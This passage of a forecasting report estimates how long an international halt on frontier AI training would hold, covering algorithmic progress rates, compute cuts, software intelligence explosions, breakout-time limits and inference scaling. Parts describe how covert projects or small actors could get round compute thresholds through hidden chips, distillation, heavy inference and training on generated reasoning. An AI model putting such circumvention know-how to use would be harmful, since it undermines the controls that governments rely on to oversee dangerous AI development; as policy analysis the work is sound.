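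This may not confirm the threefold rate for training, because the resemblance could be a coincidence. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes argues that three well-known estimates of roughly this size describe three different processes, and that distillation explains most of the gain in inference. Developers can also train a small model for much longer than would normally be efficient, so that it can match a larger one while costing less to run. Tadepalli cites one estimate that 10 to 100 times more training compute saves roughly a factor of ten at inference. The price of reaching a given benchmark score can therefore fall while the compute needed to train the model rises.

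With 13 in the holding-time formula, the 500-fold gap in the earlier example would close in 2.4 years, but the 13-fold figure is not evidence for that result. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the frontier. That finding is not evidence for it either, because running such a model takes far less computing power than training it.

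### Gains that appear only at large scale

Experiments suggest that better methods help some developers more than others, which a single yearly rate does not reflect. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports tests in which researchers removed improvements from a small transformer, one or several at a time, and measured how much more compute training then needed. Together, the tested improvements raised training efficiency less than tenfold. Adding published estimates for better data and other untested changes brought the total to less than 100-fold for 2012 to 2023, or at most 1.5-fold a year. The scaling-law approach had put the total for the same period at about 22,000-fold.

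Much of the difference may come from the size of the training runs. The transformer needed about an eighth of the compute of the older LSTM design to reach an easy target, but only a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. The researchers estimated that a notable model in 2023 typically used 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. When they extended these trends to training runs of that size, total progress came to 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year.

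Part of the measured progress may therefore come from growing compute. If developers train the same modern design on more compute each year, its advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63 per cent annually, even without new inventions, while its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at about twofold. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case, in which better algorithms help only developers who have enough training compute to exploit them. A cluster of fixed size would then eventually stop benefiting from better algorithms, and *a* in the holding-time formula would fall to 1.

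Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reached a similar conclusion using a scaled-down version of GPT-2. Three improvements that work at any scale made its training about 3.5 times as efficient. The transformer and related methods, however, have made large training runs 10 to 50 times as efficient, or more, and Josephson estimates that such methods account for perhaps 99 per cent of the cumulative gain.

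These results rely heavily on extrapolation. The LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, so applying them to 2023 models means extending a trend across about five orders of magnitude. The researchers may also have tuned the old LSTMs less well than a dedicated team would have, which would exaggerate the transformer's advantage. They did no experiments on training data, and neither they nor Josephson tested post-training. Epoch AI adds that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and that better data explains this more easily than scale does.

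The scale of these experiments matters even more for a halt. Under MIRI's hardware assumptions, the 16 H100s that its draft leaves unmonitored could complete Patel and Han's largest run in about ten minutes and a run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP in nine or ten days. The very slow progress seen in tiny experiments is therefore a poor guide to what such a cluster could do. DeepSeek-V3 is a better guide because its training took only about three times the compute the cluster could supply in two years. Josephson also reports that the model's most useful innovations work best at scale.

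Small actors would still benefit less than giant companies from future discoveries of this kind. The 63 per cent figure above corresponds to roughly a fourfold annual increase in compute. If the next major design followed the same pattern, a developer with 500 times less compute than the frontier would get about a ninth of the benefit. At threefold annual progress, that would delay the developer by about two years. Average rates overstate what a 16-chip cluster gains, but probably not by enough to turn an estimate of a few years into one of decades.

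### Which rate fits which actor

The table shows how long the 500-fold gap would take to close at each rate. The intervals are of different kinds, so their widths are not directly comparable.

| Estimate | What was held fixed | Yearly fall in compute | Time to close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small runs | Score on ten easy benchmarks | 1.57-fold (1.49 to 1.65) | 14 years (12 to 16) |
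| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2023 scale | Loss | 2.1-fold | 8.4 years |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Loss | 2.7-fold (1.8 to 6.3) | 6.3 years (3.4 to 11) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizon | 3.5-fold (2 to 40) | 5.0 years (1.7 to 9) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), main method | Score on a combined scale | 6-fold (2 to 50) | 3.5 years (1.6 to 9) |
| Ho's best guess, with post-training | General capability | 10-fold (2 to 50) | 2.7 years (1.6 to 9) |
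| Scher's best guess for catch-up | Score on ten benchmarks | 20-fold (2 to 200) | 2.1 years (1.2 to 9) |

The catch-up rate applies to a small actor copying a known capability, and 10- to 20-fold a year seems reasonable. But a halt that begins in time leaves no dangerous model to copy. Suppose a dangerous system would take 10^28 FLOP with the methods available on the first day, about 20 times the compute of the largest runs of 2025. At 20-fold a year, an actor with 16 H100s could match those 2025 models 2.1 years into the halt. That would do little harm, since people could still legally use models of that standard. To go further, the actor would have to do without a stronger model to learn from. At threefold a year, it would reach the dangerous capability 8.4 years into the halt, and having used distillation to match the 2025 models sooner would not shorten this.

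The faster rate matters if someone trains a dangerous model first. A company might have done so privately before the halt, or a covert project might succeed and lose control of its methods. The faster rate also matters in Plan A, where legal models keep improving and small actors could learn from them.

A covert project trying to pass the frontier has nobody to copy, so a rate between three- and tenfold a year fits it better. The lower end assumes that pre-training improves as it did before 2023, and the upper end that post-training keeps adding as much as it has recently. In the earlier example of 1,000 hidden H100s, the higher rate would cut the time to close the gap from 1.9 years to about 11 months. Both rates come from years when researchers got more compute every year, which a covert project would not.

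## How much AI research slows when compute is cut

A halt would end the yearly growth in researchers' computing power, and a covert project would start with only a small share of the chips. Analysts disagree about how much this would slow research. The AI Futures Project estimates that a tenfold cut in compute slows progress about sixfold. Forethought thinks that once AI systems can do the research themselves, software would probably improve faster and faster even without more chips.

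### A tenfold cut

The AI Futures Project worked out its estimate in July 2026. It counts three uses of compute as research: experiments that look for better software, AI systems that work as researchers, and the final training of new models. A tenfold cut removes nine-tenths of each. The first equation describes how a company's best model improves:

E′ = H × S

E is the model's effective compute, and E′ is how much it grows in a year. H is the computing power the company devotes to training, and S is the efficiency of its software.

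*AI Futures timelines and takeoff model Dec 2025 update* (2025) explains that two earlier models, Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE, calculate effective compute by multiplying software efficiency by training compute. This method misestimates the slowdown after a sudden compute cut. If the analyst divides total training compute by ten, the company's best model appears to lose nine-tenths of its effective compute, although the company still has the model, so the estimated slowdown is too large. If the analyst leaves the total unchanged, every new algorithm is counted as improving training runs that ended years ago, so the estimated slowdown is too small, at about twofold or less. In the new equation, a better algorithm improves only training that has not happened yet.

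The second equation describes research:

S′ / S = R / S^b

The left side is the yearly growth rate of software efficiency, R is research effort, and b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If b is 0, ideas don't get harder to find. If b is 1, the same research effort produces half as much growth once software is twice as efficient.

Suppose two projects are identical until one loses 90% of its compute, which divides its research effort by r. That project then takes N times as long as the other to make the same advance, where N is the slowdown factor. If hardware stays constant, each project's capability soon grows at the same rate as its software, so the larger project's software also improves N times as fast as the smaller one's.

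The smaller project has a tenth of the hardware for N times as long, so it puts N/10 as much computation into training. For its model to be equally capable, its software has to be 10/N times as efficient. That makes further improvements harder to find, by a factor of (10/N)^b, on top of the loss of research effort. So N = r × (10/N)^b, and solving for N gives

N = (r × 10^b)^(1/(1+b))

The team's interviews and surveys suggest that r is about 2.5. With b = 1, N is the square root of 25, or 5. The smaller project takes five times as long and uses half as much training compute, so it needs software twice as efficient.

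If b is 0, N equals r, which is 2.5, because the smaller project can find the extra software improvements without added difficulty. If b is very large, the project can barely improve its software, so it has to make up for its missing chips by training for longer, and N approaches 10.

The team's median of 6 (80 per cent interval 3.5 to 8) comes from simulations in a fuller model. The median was about 5 when the simulated cut came two years before Automated Coder. During an intelligence explosion, experiments become the main bottleneck, which should raise r. In the simple formula, r = 3.6 and b = 1 would give 6.

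The interval is wide mainly because b depends on how fast software is improving today, which nobody knows. If a given amount of research produces faster progress, the difficulty of finding new ideas must be rising more slowly, which means a lower b. One member's rough figures imply that research effort is growing about 1.8-fold a year. If software has improved threefold a year with that growth, b is 0.55 and a tenfold cut slows progress by a factor of 4.1. If it has improved tenfold a year, b is 0.26 and the factor is 3.3. So a factor of 6 may be too high for a halt that begins while people still do most of the research.

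The polled value of r has a smaller effect. Forethought reports that researchers interviewed for *AI 2027* expected their progress to be 40 per cent slower with a tenth of the compute, which implies an r of about 1.7. With b = 1, using that value lowers the slowdown factor from 5 to 4.1.

Two simplifications probably make the estimate too low. The formula leaves out the period just after the cut, when progress falls by the full factor of ten before partly recovering. It also treats AI development as one continuous training run, but developers sometimes have to start over, which takes much longer with few chips.

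### A thirtieth of the compute

Under the sixfold rule, cutting compute by a factor of k slows progress by a factor of k^0.78. The earlier estimate that a covert project would need about 14 years to do one year's work applies this rule to a project with a thirtieth of a leading company's compute.

The covert project in *AI 2040* has 1/200 of the compute used for AI research and development worldwide, so comparing it with the whole industry instead gives a 62-fold slowdown under the same rule. This would be the better comparison if the leading companies depended heavily on one another's discoveries and the covert project had to make them all itself.

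Copying has the opposite effect. If legal research continued at full speed and a covert project could copy all of it, the project would trail a leading company only by the time software takes to become 30 times as efficient. This would take 1.5 years if efficiency grows tenfold a year and 3.1 years if it grows threefold. A full halt would leave much less research to copy, so the 14-fold figure fits a full halt better than it fits Plan A.

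The team calculated the factor of 14 by comparing two projects whose compute and staff both stop growing on the day of the cut. In the scenario's unrestricted race, the leading companies would have kept adding chips, so a covert project with a fixed stock of chips would be more than 14 times slower than those companies.

All these figures apply the sixfold rule beyond the evidence for it. The rule assumes a constant elasticity: each tenfold loss of compute has the same proportional effect on research, however little compute is left. The team estimated that effect by polling researchers, and one member says it might not be constant even across a single factor of ten today. Researchers who lose compute would presumably drop their least useful experiments first, so a second cut could slow research more than the first. With too little compute, a project could no longer run certain experiments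 at all.

The rule is just as uncertain where compute is plentiful. A company that has more chips than it can usefully run in parallel would lose little from a modest cut.

### When compute stops growing

A halt could slow research without taking away anyone's chips. A member of the AI Futures Project used the team's model, with Kokotajlo's parameters, to test a freeze on both experiment and training compute from the start of 2029. In the model, going from Automated Coder to superintelligence took four years instead of 1.33, so the freeze slowed takeoff about threefold. The member thought this slowdown was probably a slight underestimate, because the model leaves out how AI would help design chips in an unrestricted race.

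Whitfill and colleagues studied a milder case, in which compute keeps growing but more slowly. They assume that a model's time horizon depends on its effective compute, and that algorithmic progress depends on the compute researchers have for experiments. Between 2019 and 2025, time horizons doubled about every seven months while compute grew at a steady rate. If both assumptions hold, the two growth rates are proportional, so halving the growth of compute halves the growth of time horizons.

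This result holds only if a given proportional increase in training compute lengthens time horizons by the same factor at every scale, whatever the algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues checked this assumption by comparing Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models, using 30 data points that covered about four orders of magnitude of compute. They estimated most of the time horizons from benchmark scores, but measured the Llama models directly on METR's tasks.

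A single slope explained 91 per cent of the variation within each combination of model family and benchmark, and 95 per cent after the researchers corrected for the fact that Llama's training text does not grow with model size. The slope implies that ten times more compute makes time horizons about 2.8 times longer. The largest models fell slightly below the line.

They then applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which the growth of compute slows from about 2028. The model predicts that AI able to complete month-long tasks half the time will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and that AI able to complete them 80 per cent of the time will arrive seven years later than on the old trend. More distant milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins. If the dip among the largest models is real, even AI that completes week-long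 tasks half the time is delayed by seven years instead of two.

The paper leaves researchers out of its main model, but this makes little difference to the forecast. If researchers are included and hiring continues at its recent pace, halving compute growth reduces time-horizon growth by about 45 per cent instead of 50. A bigger limitation is that the paper assumes AI labour cannot drive progress without more compute, which rules out a software-only intelligence explosion.

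The proportional rule describes the model's long-run behavior, in which zero growth in compute means zero growth in time horizons. If a halt froze inputs, the model could take a very long time to reach that state, and until then research would continue but get steadily slower.

The sixfold slowdown applies to a project that has lost nine-tenths of its own training hardware. It doesn't apply to a small actor waiting for better algorithms, because an actor with 16 H100s has the same 16 chips before and after the halt. This actor's progress depends on how fast other people improve the software. A tenfold cut in those people's compute makes each improvement take r times as long, or about 2.5 times, whatever the value of b. The end of growth in their compute can slow them more than the cut does.

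The table applies the research equation to the 500-fold gap. It assumes that research effort was growing 1.8-fold a year before the halt, with about 70 per cent of that growth coming from compute and the rest from the number of researchers doubling each year. It also assumes that all algorithms remain public and that AI systems do not take over the research.

| Research during the halt | Holding time if progress was threefold a year | Holding time if progress was tenfold a year |
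|---|---|---|
| Compute and researchers keep growing | 5.7 years | 2.7 years |
| Compute frozen, researchers keep doubling | 13 years | 4.5 years |
| Compute cut tenfold, researchers keep doubling | 18 years | 8 years |
| Compute cut tenfold, number of researchers frozen | about 120 years | 17 years |

The 120-year figure assumes that ideas keep getting harder to find at the same rate for over a century and that nobody discovers a new paradigm, so it is not a forecast. The 18-year figure is unrealistically short, because the number of human researchers can't double every year for 18 years. But the table shows that scarce compute can turn an estimate of a few years into one of decades if software was improving fairly slowly before the halt. If software was improving tenfold a year, even a severe cut gives an estimate of well under two decades.

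Most of the difference between the last two rows comes from the supply of researchers. People cannot multiply that quickly, but AI systems could.

### Research that accelerates without new chips

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that progress could accelerate on a fixed stock of chips. Once AI can do all the research, better software lets developers run more or better AI researchers on the same hardware, who then improve the software again. Whether each round is faster or slower than the last depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

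Forethought's later model expresses this as a returns parameter, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the cumulative effort of researchers doubles. Progress accelerates if the parameter is above 1, because each improvement adds more research capacity than the next one requires, and slows down if it is below 1. Forethought starts its estimate from image recognition, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers, and then makes five adjustments.

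| Evidence or adjustment | Returns parameter |
|---|---|
| Training efficiency in image recognition | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Post-training brings further gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware on which to find new methods | 1.7 |
| The easier ideas run out before 2030 | 1.2 |

Forethought's median is 1.2, with a possible error of a factor of three either way, so its range runs from 0.4 to 3.6. On a logarithmic scale, about 60 per cent of that range lies above 1, which gives a 60 per cent chance of acceleration. That chance is quite sensitive to the adjustments. The adjustment that matters most for a halt, the reduction from 4 to 3 for experiment compute, is a judgement. If the right figure were 2, the median would fall to about 0.8 and the chance of acceleration to about 39 per cent.

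Forethought's median estimate is that replacing every human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast would make software progress eight times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a range from 2 to 32. Most of the speed comes from this initial switch. Progress barely accelerates afterwards at the median, with each doubling of software efficiency taking about 3 per cent less time than the one before.

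Forethought assumes that software efficiency has recently doubled every three months. An eightfold speed-up would shorten that to about 11 days, so the 500-fold gap, which is nine doublings, would close in a little over three months. An actor with 16 H100s could not run that many AI researchers, but someone with a large data centre could, and the small actor might then obtain the results. Eth and Davidson, who wrote the earlier Forethought paper, warn that rapid software progress would quickly make policies based on computing power out of date.

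Forethought considers two obstacles: a fixed stock of chips limits the number of experiments, and training each new generation of AI could take months. It argues that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs, so both could get faster as software improves. This argument seems weaker for a company at the frontier, which tends to use the saved compute for larger models, than for someone trying to reach a fixed level of danger with fewer chips. Forethought also tested a version in which developers must retrain each model from scratch, and the main conclusions did not change.

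The estimates of the initial speed-up rely heavily on researchers' expectations. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* is a survey of only five researchers, who guessed that abundant AI labour would make overall progress 2 to 20 times as fast, but stressed how uncertain they were. They expected experiments to be the main constraint, but thought AI could get more out of each one by eliminating bugs, stopping failed runs early and testing ideas at smaller scales.

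*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* supports the same conclusion with a thought experiment about an AI company that has the usual amount of compute but a fifth as many employees, who think 50 times more slowly and are less talented. If this company would make much less progress, then labour matters even when compute is fixed, and adding many fast AI researchers should speed up progress a good deal. The inference could fail if companies have already hired about as many people as their compute can support, because losing researchers would then slow progress much more than adding them would speed it up.

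### The assumptions behind the disagreement

The two groups' estimates of the effect of a compute cut are closer than their headline figures. In Forethought's model, a tenfold cut would reduce both the number of experiments and the number of AI researchers that a company could run. At the median settings, each software improvement would take four to six times as long, depending on which of two versions of the model's equation is used. This is close to the AI Futures Project's estimate. An intelligence explosion can accelerate on fixed hardware and still be several times slower with a tenth of that hardware.

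They disagree mainly about how far extra labour can replace experiments. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution. When it is near zero, researchers and compute are useful only in fixed proportions, like drivers and taxis. When it is well above 1, plenty of one can largely make up for a shortage of the other. Forethought assumes a value of exactly 1, so more AI labour always speeds up research, though with diminishing returns. In the AI Futures Project's model, extra coding labour alone can raise research effort at most 15-fold. In Whitfill and colleagues' main model, labour has no separate effect.

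Data from AI companies has not settled how much research slows when compute is cut. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute in two ways. Their basic model found that the two are strong substitutes, which would allow AI to improve itself without many more chips. When they allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments, the estimate fell to about zero, meaning labour could hardly replace compute. Which estimate applies depends on whether important discoveries need experiments near the scale of the largest models. Whitfill and Wu also had to construct their measures of research compute and wages from limited data, and they plan randomised trials to get a better answer.

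If the second estimate is right, a tenfold cut in compute would slow research tenfold. In the AI Futures Project's formula, r = 10 gives a slowdown factor of 10 for any value of b. Adding AI researchers without adding hardware would then help almost not at all, and a software-only intelligence explosion could not start. Josephson also considers such an explosion less likely if the most important advances only show their value in large training runs.

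The groups also differ on how fast ideas get harder to find. Forethought's median settings are equivalent to b = 0.25, close to the value implied by tenfold annual progress before a halt. The AI Futures Project's figure of 6 requires a higher b, a higher r or both. At b = 0.25, AI researchers can multiply slightly faster than ideas get harder to find, but at b = 1 they fall far behind unless each software improvement also makes them much better at research.

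Newer work does not necessarily address the dispute. Tadepalli's model of a software intelligence explosion (October 2026) covers when AI labour can replace human labour, but not the conditions under which a shortage of compute would prevent an explosion.

A covert project that already had Forethought's automated researchers, but only a thirtieth of a leading company's chips, would be 8 to 15 times slower than that company on the median settings. The eightfold speed-up from automation would roughly offset this, so the project's software would improve at half to all of the 2020–2024 pace, much faster than in a covert project that depended on human researchers.

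## How the starting date changes the length of a halt

In the holding-time formula, halving the logarithm of the gap shortens a halt as much as doubling the logarithm of the rate at which the gap closes. Governments can still slow research after a halt begins, but they cannot change the gap they started with, which shrinks every year they delay the halt.

The more a halt would slow research, the more a delayed start shortens it. Suppose that before the halt, better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a dangerous system threefold each year. If the halt does nothing to slow research, a year's delay shortens it by one year, and an actor with 16 H100s can train a dangerous system on the same date either way. If the halt makes algorithmic progress five times slower, a year's delay shortens it by five years, because one year of ordinary progress equals five years of progress under the halt.

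The table shows what a two-year delay costs against an actor with 16 H100s.

| Compute a dangerous run would need today | No slowdown, start today | No slowdown, start in two years | Fivefold slowdown, start today | Fivefold slowdown, start in two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 5.7 years | 3.7 years | 28 years | 18 years |
| 10^28 FLOP | 8.4 years | 6.4 years | 42 years | 32 years |
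| 10^30 FLOP | 12.6 years | 10.6 years | 63 years | 53 years |

A covert project gains more from a delay in starting the halt, because there are then more chips to hide. If the project can hide a fixed share of the world's chips and the stock grows fivefold a year (roughly the AI Futures Project's forecast for the early 2030s), a year's delay shrinks its gap 15-fold. Algorithmic progress alone would take about two and a half years to shrink the gap that much.

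### An unknown danger line

The rows of the table span more than three orders of magnitude because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system needs. Developers can predict a model's loss from its training compute, but MIRI points out that loss means little until someone links it to real-world capabilities. The predictions also assume fixed algorithms and data. MIRI thinks solid forecasts might become possible if a halt had effectively stopped progress in both, but the first limits would have to be set before then. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, and recommends braking hard.

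Existing models give a rough lower bound on the compute a dangerous system would need. GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10^27 operations to train and has not caused a catastrophe. But this bound assumes that a dangerous system would use similar methods, and comparisons with the human brain suggest that better methods might need far less compute. It also assumes that people have already discovered what existing models can do.

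The starting date also changes what a fixed limit allows. When MIRI explained its limits in November 2025, it imagined the agreement taking effect one to two years later. If training efficiency triples each year, a run of 10^24 FLOP in November 2027 would achieve what took 9 × 10^24 FLOP two years earlier, which is nearly twice the training compute of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. If efficiency rises tenfold each year, the same run would achieve what took 10^26 FLOP, about five times the training compute of GPT-4. The draft lets the coalition revise its limits, and the coalition would probably have to do so before the first inspection.

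### Late cuts in compute

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's slowdown estimate used the project's account of software progress to model attacks on AI infrastructure. In this model, an early attack on the chip supply chain that also removed 90 per cent of the leading lab's present and future compute delayed superintelligence by about 7.5 years. The same attack delayed it by about six months if it came shortly before superintelligence would have finished training. The commenter gave the same figures for the United States and China.

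The full write-up is less optimistic about the early case. Its rule of thumb is a delay of one to five years, and an attack in the final year before superintelligence gained no more than three years in any scenario. Losing existing chips matters little while the world is making more of them each year. The loss of future chips matters much more, but only early on, because most of the necessary chips are already installed by the time very powerful models exist. A government could also recover much of the lost time by giving the surviving chips to its leading developer.

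The sixfold slowdown estimate helps explain the pattern. If a permanent tenfold cut makes the remaining work take six times as long, it adds five months of delay for each month of work left at the time of the cut. A delay of 7.5 years then corresponds to 18 months of remaining work, and a delay of six months to about five weeks. The attack model is more complicated because the victim rebuilds, but in both cases a cut can only slow the work that remains.

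These results assume a government that keeps racing and replaces its chips as fast as it can. The members of a halt would have agreed not to do that, so the results are not estimates of how long a halt would hold. The late result is more relevant to a covert project that had nearly finished when the controls began, or to a company that had quietly done most of the work. Cutting off either one's compute at that point might gain only months, however good the inspections were afterwards.

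### How far capabilities had moved by late 2026

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks their time horizons. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) put the best model's time horizon at around 50 minutes in March 2025 and found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, the best would have reached six hours by November 2026, but progress has been faster. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) gives the doubling time on METR's plot as four months. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were still improving quickly and getting harder to measure.

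The pace of progress has surprised even people who study these trends closely. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR predicted that the best time horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), Cotra thought this prediction was much too conservative, because a new model had reached about 12 hours (with a very wide interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours).

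Suppose, for illustration, that the danger begins with AI that succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person a year, or about 2,000 hours. If the length of task that frontier AI can do at that success rate doubles every four months, it would grow from 12 hours in early 2026 to 2,000 hours around the middle of 2028. A halt would have to start before then, preferably well before.

Errors in the measurements would not change this date much. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. This changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent. A systematic error in the human times could make every time horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, which would shift the date by about five months either way if time horizons double every four months.

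It is less clear that each doubling represents the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, so some of the early growth may have been relatively easy to achieve.

A bigger doubt is whether the tasks resemble real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80 per cent reliability, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold difference equals about 20 months of growth if time horizons double every four months, and Naam thinks the difference is growing. METR also found weaknesses in judgement in its own tests. According to Newsroom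 America, METR staff found none of the evaluations designed by an AI model useful.

AI research may be the ability that matters most for a halt. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main statistical estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

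Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so Lorica considers it unclear how well the findings apply to more complex real-world work.

Faster research of this kind would make each year of delay shorten the halt by more. If algorithms were improving twice as fast as the threefold rate assumes, the compute needed would fall ninefold a year, and each year of delay would narrow the gap by as much as two years of progress at the threefold rate. Under a halt that slowed research to a fifth of that threefold pace, each year of delay would shorten the holding time by ten years instead of five.

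### Models that outlive the start of a halt

Whether a halt could slow research that much depends partly on the models that already exist. MIRI's draft lets people keep using them and post-train them with up to 10^23 FLOP, which 16 H100s could supply in 73 days. MIRI acknowledges that compliance with the research restrictions would be harder to verify if models able to do AI research became widespread.

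The existing models may also be more capable than anyone has discovered. One online writer argues that nobody knows the upper limit of what a model could do with enough effort, because developers never have time to find out. They replace the underlying model within about a year and the flagship version within months, and it makes little sense to keep studying an old model when a better one is available. The writer thinks researchers last got nearly everything out of a language model with BERT, which thousands of people studied for years after 2018. A halt would recreate those conditions, because researchers would have no new model to move on to.

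The writer's example is the claim that a strong team could get today's best models to automate 95 per cent of current AI research tasks, given four years and a tenth of the compute used in pre-training. Most people who worry about AI risk would probably reject this claim, but the writer sees no way to disprove it. A critic replied that people could judge it fairly well by extrapolating trends, with some effort. MIRI's draft would block this route on legal chips, because a tenth of GPT-6 Astra's training compute is about 10^26 FLOP, a thousand times the draft's limit on post-training. But better prompts, and better software for letting models use tools and divide up long tasks, would need hardly any training compute.

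Developers can also get more from a model by letting it reason for longer. *The Inference Gap* warns that they could reach frontier capabilities by combining a training run below a legal threshold with heavy inference. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) tested how far this weakens MIRI's limits. It was a project for MIRI's fellowship programme and does not necessarily reflect MIRI's views.

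The study grouped public test results by training compute and by the number of tokens the models produced. To score 70 per cent on a science test, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while those trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that making up for a tenfold cut in training compute takes about 25 times as much inference (1.4 orders of magnitude), although these two token counts differ only 14-fold. Both figures fall within an earlier estimate of 10- to 100-fold.

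An actor who could cut the training compute it needs tenfold this way would shorten the halt by 2.1 years at threefold annual progress, and by about ten years if research were five times slower. The saving probably can't grow much larger. If each tenfold cut in training compute takes 25 times as much inference, a thousandfold cut would take roughly 16,000 times as much, and the scores stopped rising beyond a certain number of tokens. Extra training compute also seems to help most on hard tasks. OpenAI released two open models on the same day, one trained with nine times the compute of the other. On a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from each additional token.

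The data are limited, however. Most of the tests have checkable answers, the training compute of many models is itself an estimate, and the study did not cover repeated sampling, which means running a model many times and keeping the best attempt. Newer models could also use more tokens before their scores levelled off.

Ruiloba Portilla is more worried about using inference to produce training data. A model reasons at length, developers keep the good answers, and a new model of similar size learns to give them without the long reasoning. The new model can then reason from a better starting point, and the cycle repeats. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go in a similar way. The study could not observe whether AI companies do this. But the cost of running one set of benchmarks fell by a median of 73-fold a year, so the reasoning is getting much cheaper to produce. Weighted averages ranged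 from 27-fold to 32,000-fold, depending on whether they included one outlying score level.

During a halt, this work would look much like ordinary use of a permitted model until somebody trained on the results. Inspectors who watched only for large training runs could miss most of it. The draft's limits on training and post-training would still restrict training on the results, and its research restrictions would partly limit improvements in data.

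### Limits based on breakout time

A proposal that circulated online in September 2026 would set the limits by working backwards from these problems. It borrows the term "breakout time" from the Iran nuclear deal, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year from a bomb. For AI, breakout time is how long a skilled, well-funded team would need to get from the most capable permitted models to dangerous ones. The proposal counts a model as dangerous if it can improve itself without human help or enable people to carry out biological attacks.

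A permitted model can be harmless and still too close to the danger line. The proposal's author expects the last fifth of the distance to take less time than the fifth before it, because better models speed up the research. Enriched uranium is different, since having half the material for a bomb doesn't help anyone enrich the other half.

The proposal recommends a breakout time of two to three years, so that governments would still have one year if the estimate were badly wrong. Governments could lengthen the breakout time by permitting fewer chips or only weaker models, and would tighten either limit if somebody leaked a better algorithm. In September, the author thought AI was only one or two years from full self-improvement, so he or she wanted companies to delete at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1.

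Deletion would set everyone back only to the best models whose weights are already public, which the author estimates are six to eight months behind the leaders. If a halt made progress five times slower, recovering those six to eight months of ordinary progress would take 30 to 40 months. Deletion would work only if no copies remained.

Under the formula, a three-year breakout time requires a 27-fold gap if the compute needed falls threefold a year, and a 1,000-fold gap if it falls tenfold a year. The proposal's safety margin is about as large as the disagreement over the rate of algorithmic progress. A 27-fold gap would last 1.1 years if the compute needed fell 20-fold a year, which is Scher's best guess for catching up with existing models.

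To set such a limit, governments would need to know how quickly a strong team could work with a given number of chips and the permitted models as assistants, and how much more those models could do after years of effort to improve them. They would also need to know how long it would take to detect a breakout and respond to it, because a two-year breakout time is of little use if detection takes 18 months and the response another year.

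Evaluators could collect some of this evidence by withholding a recent discovery from a team and timing how long the team took to make it. They could also give a team the models and chips of 2025 and time how long it took to match a model from 2026. But such trials can only measure progress that developers have already made. If progress speeds up near the danger line, as the proposal assumes, the trials would overestimate the breakout time. Directly testing whether a team needs three years could also take three years.

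## Chip prices and performance if leading-edge fabrication were frozen

The other rate in the holding-time formula is h, the yearly growth in an actor's computing power. It matters only for actors limited by money rather than by a cap on chips, and its effect depends on how fast algorithms improve. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the current growth in price-performance shortens the 5.7-year example by about a year and a half. If a halt made research five times slower, the same growth would shorten the example from 28 years to ten. Cheaper chips therefore shorten a halt much more when it succeeds in slowing research, which is a reason to freeze chipmaking as well.

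### How fast AI chips have improved

Epoch AI estimates that price-performance has grown by 49 per cent a year since 2023, with a 90 per cent interval of 36 to 66 per cent. The estimate covers 24 data-centre chips, weighted by how much buyers spent on each, and uses constant dollars. At a = 3, the holding time stays between 3.9 and 4.4 years across the whole interval.

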